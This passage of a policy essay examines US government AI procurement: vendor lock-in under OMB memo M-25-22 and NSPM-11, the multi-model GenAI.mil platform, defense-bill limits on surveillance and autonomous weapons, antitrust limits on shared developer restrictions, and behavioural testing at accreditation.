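In April 2025, OMB addressed vendor lock-in with memo M-25-22 (Vought, 2025, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*). The memo applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to renewals from that date. It probably does not cover the first one-dollar chatbot deals, which were signed a few weeks earlier, in August.

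An agency's AI contracts must include terms that:

- reduce the risk that changing vendors becomes too expensive
- let the agency test the system regularly, for example every quarter, and share the results internally
- stop the vendor from training its commercial models on the agency's non-public data without consent

The memo suggests that vendors hand over knowledge, make data and models portable, give the agency rights to code and models produced under the contract, and be open about licences and prices. It leaves the exact wording on lock-in to each agency, so an agency could probably comply with a fairly weak clause.

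Even a strong clause can't make everything portable:

| What the agency has built up | Can it use this with another vendor's model? |
|---|---|
| Files and saved conversations | Yes, if the vendor exports them in a usable format |
| Prompts | Yes, but staff have to re-test them |
| Code that connects the model to other software | Partly, if the agency has the rights to it |
| Its own test questions | Yes |
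| A tuned version of a closed model | Generally only the examples used for tuning |
| A tuned open-weight model | Yes, on any approved hardware with enough capacity |

Portability could help a cautious developer win its first contract. A department that fears getting stuck with a model's refusals may avoid that model, and being able to switch easily makes it less risky to try. After the sale, though, easy switching weakens the developer's bargaining position.

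Some of the memo's other suggestions could weaken safety constraints directly. Vought says agencies can favour open-source licences for models when they compare bids. The memo also encourages agencies to make vendors restore an older version of a model if a new one misses performance standards. If a developer found that its model was too willing to help track individuals, it might release a version that refuses. An agency that measures performance by the share of requests answered could then fail the new version, and the developer would have to bring back the old one.

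M-25-22 does not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI used in national security systems, so it would not have covered Claude on classified networks. President Trump addressed those agencies and systems in a separate memorandum, NSPM-11, on June 5, 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as ordering the "rapid onboarding" of advanced models from several vendors. Agencies had 120 days, until October 3, to update their purchasing procedures, according to CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies*.

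NSPM-11 also requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially modify a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. That is reasonable for a system that troops rely on, but it could conflict with the full discretion OpenAI says it has over the filters around its models on classified networks. If OpenAI tightened a filter to block a new kind of surveillance request, officials could call that a material modification and withhold approval.

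Agency heads must also end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Together, these measures make vendors easier to replace and make it riskier for them to refuse.

### Several models on one platform

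The Pentagon has tried to loosen lock-in on GenAI.mil by offering more than one model. The platform had only Gemini from its launch in December 2025 until August 31, 2026, when the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok. By then, more than 1.7 million people had used the platform, out of a workforce of over 3 million. MeriTalk reported that the department described adding Grok as "eliminating vendor lock".

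Users log in and choose one of the three products. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* points out that they can put the same question to the other two for second and third opinions. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that comparing answers also helps users learn that the models differ in accuracy and speed.

Each product has its own workspace. The Department of War says ChatGPT Mil, the military version, has projects and "custom GPTs", which are saved assistants with their own instructions. Grok has projects and reusable "playbooks". A logistics office could copy the text of its instructions from one product to another, but the department's announcements don't describe a way to transfer a whole custom GPT or playbook, so the office could become dependent on ChatGPT even with two rivals available on the same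 site.

The official who preferred using Claude at home also complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil has no API, which would let other software send requests to a model. The official said users can't build agents there, which seems to conflict with the Pentagon's statement in May that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of them. The official may have meant agents that work in other programs, such as email, while the Pentagon was probably counting assistants that stay inside the platform.

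The missing API makes the models less useful but also easier to replace, since offices have fewer connections to rebuild. If the department adds one, it could keep the models easy to replace by using the same interface for all of them.

Staff can still become locked in to the platform itself. In January 2026 the Navy made GenAI.mil its mandatory generative AI platform for controlled unclassified information and told commands to move to it by April 30, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). The platform was meant to offer a choice of models, but at that point it had only Gemini, and it did not offer a choice until four months later. A developer that the Pentagon keeps off GenAI.mil, as it has Anthropic, loses those offices as customers even if their staff would prefer its model.

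GSA launched USAi, a platform for civilian agencies, in August 2025. Agencies can use it to compare models from different vendors before buying, with no up-front cost, according to GSA's *AI in Action* (2025). An agency could run its own prompts on several models there and count the refusals, which would help it meet M-25-22's requirement to test products before purchase wherever practicable. USAi's dashboards track performance and use, but GSA does not list refusals or political slant among their measures.

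Emil Michael has given two reasons for wanting several models. In May he called it "irresponsible" to rely on any one partner and added that the partner in question "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted", DefenseScoop reported. In September he told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake, whichever company made it, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. A second model protects the Pentagon if a developer refuses its terms or falls behind.

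### Could competition reward caution?

Competition might still help safety constraints if agencies want different things. A veterans' hospital might prefer a model that declines to guess at a drug dose. A developer's ban on surveillance might reassure an office that holds sensitive records. If several models were approved, each office could choose the one that suited it, and no developer's values would dominate. If three models gave staff different recommendations on a border dispute, the staff would at least see that the advice depended partly on the model.

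A second model can also make a constraint easier to accept. In the earlier example, the constraint left the agency worse off by 2 a month and the best rival was worse by only 1, so the agency would eventually leave. But if the agency can send the forbidden requests to the rival and keep the first model for everything else, and this leaves it worse off by only 0.1 a month, it has no reason to drop the first developer, even if switching is free.

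The Pentagon did not reason this way about Claude, even on GenAI.mil, where it could have sent any work forbidden to Claude to Gemini instead. An agency that insists on the same term from every vendor gives up the main benefit of having vendors with different limits.

The argument that competition rewards caution is, for now, mostly a prediction. The best evidence would be an agency that paid more, or accepted a weaker model, to get stricter limits. GSA's expanded agreement with Anthropic in October 2026 shows that civilian agencies will buy from a developer with firm limits, but GSA promoted the discount. The National Security Agency apparently wanted Mythos for its ability to find software flaws. Neither is an example of an agency choosing caution.

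Even if some agencies choose cautious models, an office that wants to profile a million Americans can pick a different one. The cautious model's developer avoids taking part, which may matter a great deal to its staff, but the people being profiled are no better off unless the other models also refuse or do the job worse.

### Writing the limits into law

A statute would apply whichever model an agency used. It would also narrow what the Pentagon's "any lawful use" contract terms allow. If Congress banned using AI to profile Americans from purchased data, the ban would limit what every vendor's contract permits, without renegotiation.

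Congress has mostly asked for information so far. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. Another section requires intelligence agencies to track the safety and lawfulness of their AI systems, according to Lawfare, but neither provision bans any use of AI.

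In May and June 2026, senators introduced several bills that go further, most of them from Democrats. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares them with the House and Senate versions of the next annual defense authorization act, which sets military policy.

| Measure | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | Bans monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting people in the United States | Bans lethal force without appropriate human judgment, but the defense secretary can waive this | The Senate defense bill includes similar bans |
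| Senators Coons and Reed's RAIDA Act | Less specific than rival bills | Requires testing and review, with exemptions for some weapons | Main basis for the Senate defense bill's AI rules |
| Senate defense bill, S. 4784 | Bans certain surveillance activities | Requires appropriate human judgment, with no waiver in the ban | Committee finished its version on June 10 |
| House defense bill, H.R. 8800 | No comparable ban reported | Requires an updated Pentagon policy within a year | The full House has passed it |

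The Senate bill covers the same two subjects as Anthropic's limits but would allow more than they do. It would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee largely accepts lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Commanders or operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, but the weapon could apparently still choose a target and fire while an operator watched.

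That might not be much of a check at the speed of recent operations. Just Security reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in a sworn declaration that Grok had contributed to Maven's work in a campaign that hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes. Many people can review targets at the same time, so each reviewer may have had much longer per target. But none of the bills specifies how much time or information a reviewer needs.

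The bills also focus more on weapons than on the analysis that leads to a strike. The House version is broader in one respect, because its policy update would cover AI that supports or recommends decisions about the use of force, which could include a model that ranks targets for a human commander.

The strength of the surveillance protections depends largely on the final wording. The Arms Control Association found the Senate committee's protections less specific than those in other Democratic bills. If the final text bans "surveillance" without mentioning purchased data, the Pentagon's lawyers could argue that compiling profiles from a data broker's records is still legal. OpenAI's contract does mention purchased data.

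Field (2026) sees both versions as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. Neither had become law by mid-October. Just Security had expected both chambers to pass their versions in July, but *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the full House's bill with the Senate committee's. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for strong guardrails in the final act. Negotiators from the two chambers usually agree on a compromise, which Congress passes in December or January.

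The administration may change the weapons policy sooner than the House bill would require. NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, while the bill would allow a year after it becomes law. NSPM-11 also bars agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance, which adds little because such surveillance is already banned. The privacy group EPIC writes in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

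A statute avoids the objection that nobody elected the developer, but it is slow to pass, and on a classified network it may be as hard to enforce as a usage policy. Still, it gives inspectors general and congressional committees a clear rule to base investigations on, and officials who break it can't dismiss the violation as a dispute with a supplier.

### What if every vendor had the same limits?

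An agency gains little by changing vendors if the new one has the same constraint, so limits shared by all vendors would hold even if agencies could switch easily. The simplest way to get shared limits is for the government to write them into its standard contracts. A future administration could require every vendor to prohibit the use of its model for mass surveillance, much as the current one requires them to allow "any lawful use". This would raise no obvious antitrust problem, because the government would be setting terms for its own purchases.

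Developers take more risk if they agree on limits among themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promised one another not to sell to the Pentagon without a ban on mass surveillance, the government could call this a boycott of a customer.

Good intentions might not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society said price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to take new cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers had argued that better pay would improve their clients' defence.

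The AI developers could reply that both cases were about price, while their agreement would exclude only a narrow use and leave them free to compete on price and quality. A court might then weigh the agreement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. The outcome would be uncertain, and private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect triple damages. The Justice Department also enforces the Sherman Act, and in 2026 it was defending the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in court.

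Developers have legally safer options than agreeing on a limit. Each can adopt the same limit independently, even after seeing a rival do so, because antitrust law prohibits the agreement, not having the same limit. They can also lobby Congress together for a statutory ban, since antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying. They could help write a voluntary safety standard through an open standards body, if each remained free to sell products that don't meet it. An agency could then require the standard.

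The Defense Production Act also lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies, and it gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic's restrictions, so the Trump administration is unlikely to use it to protect such restrictions.

Even a lawful agreement would work only if nearly every capable developer joined. xAI has already accepted the Pentagon's terms, apparently without asking for limits, and agencies can retrain open-weight models. If xAI's models or open-weight ones were good enough for the work the other developers refused, the agreement would mainly shift that work to those models.

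### Testing behaviour at accreditation

The government could also fill the gap in its security reviews by examining a model's behaviour at the same time.

Congress has ordered something close to this. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defense act requires the Pentagon to set up a team, led by its chief digital and AI officer, to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance, testing and compliance with ethical principles, as well as FedRAMP security requirements. It is due by June 1, 2027, and the department must assess its major AI systems by January 1, 2028. By then developers will probably have replaced most of the models in use today.

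A "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year in the department. A targeting tool used by 40 analysts might therefore not need the mandatory assessment, even though a mistake in it might do more harm than one in a widely used chatbot. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. They also note that Congress set no minimum performance standards, so the department can largely decide what counts as a good result.

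That discretion matters for safety constraints. If a model refuses to compile profiles of Americans who have broken no law, a tester could record the refusal as a safeguard or as a failure to perform a lawful task. If the department adds a pass mark based on how many requests a model answers, accreditation would start to select against developers that train their models to be cautious.

A report without a pass mark would avoid some of this. It could work as follows:

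1. Independent testers write questions and keep them secret from the developer. The set includes routine requests, clearly illegal ones and contested political topics.
2. They run the model with the instructions and filters that the agency plans to use.
3. They add the results to the accreditation package, with examples of what the model refused.
4. They repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model.

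M-25-22 already tells civilian agencies to use their own data in independent evaluations and says vendors should not have access to that data. The new step would be to run the evaluation once and share the results, so that each agency did not have to start again.

Such a report would help the buyer more than the developer. A department could see which model suited its work and what it would lose by switching. The developer could use the report to show that its model refused only a narrow set of requests, which might ease fears that it would refuse unpredictably during an operation. But officials could also use it to find the replacement most likely to do what the developer forbids.

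Testing could also increase lock-in if it delayed approval. M-25-22 tells agencies to look for new companies, but another review would be hardest on small developers, even with the faster FedRAMP 20x process. The government could limit the burden by paying for the tests and testing each model once, with the results applying to every host that offers it. A host would then need to repeat only the questions that its own filters might affect.
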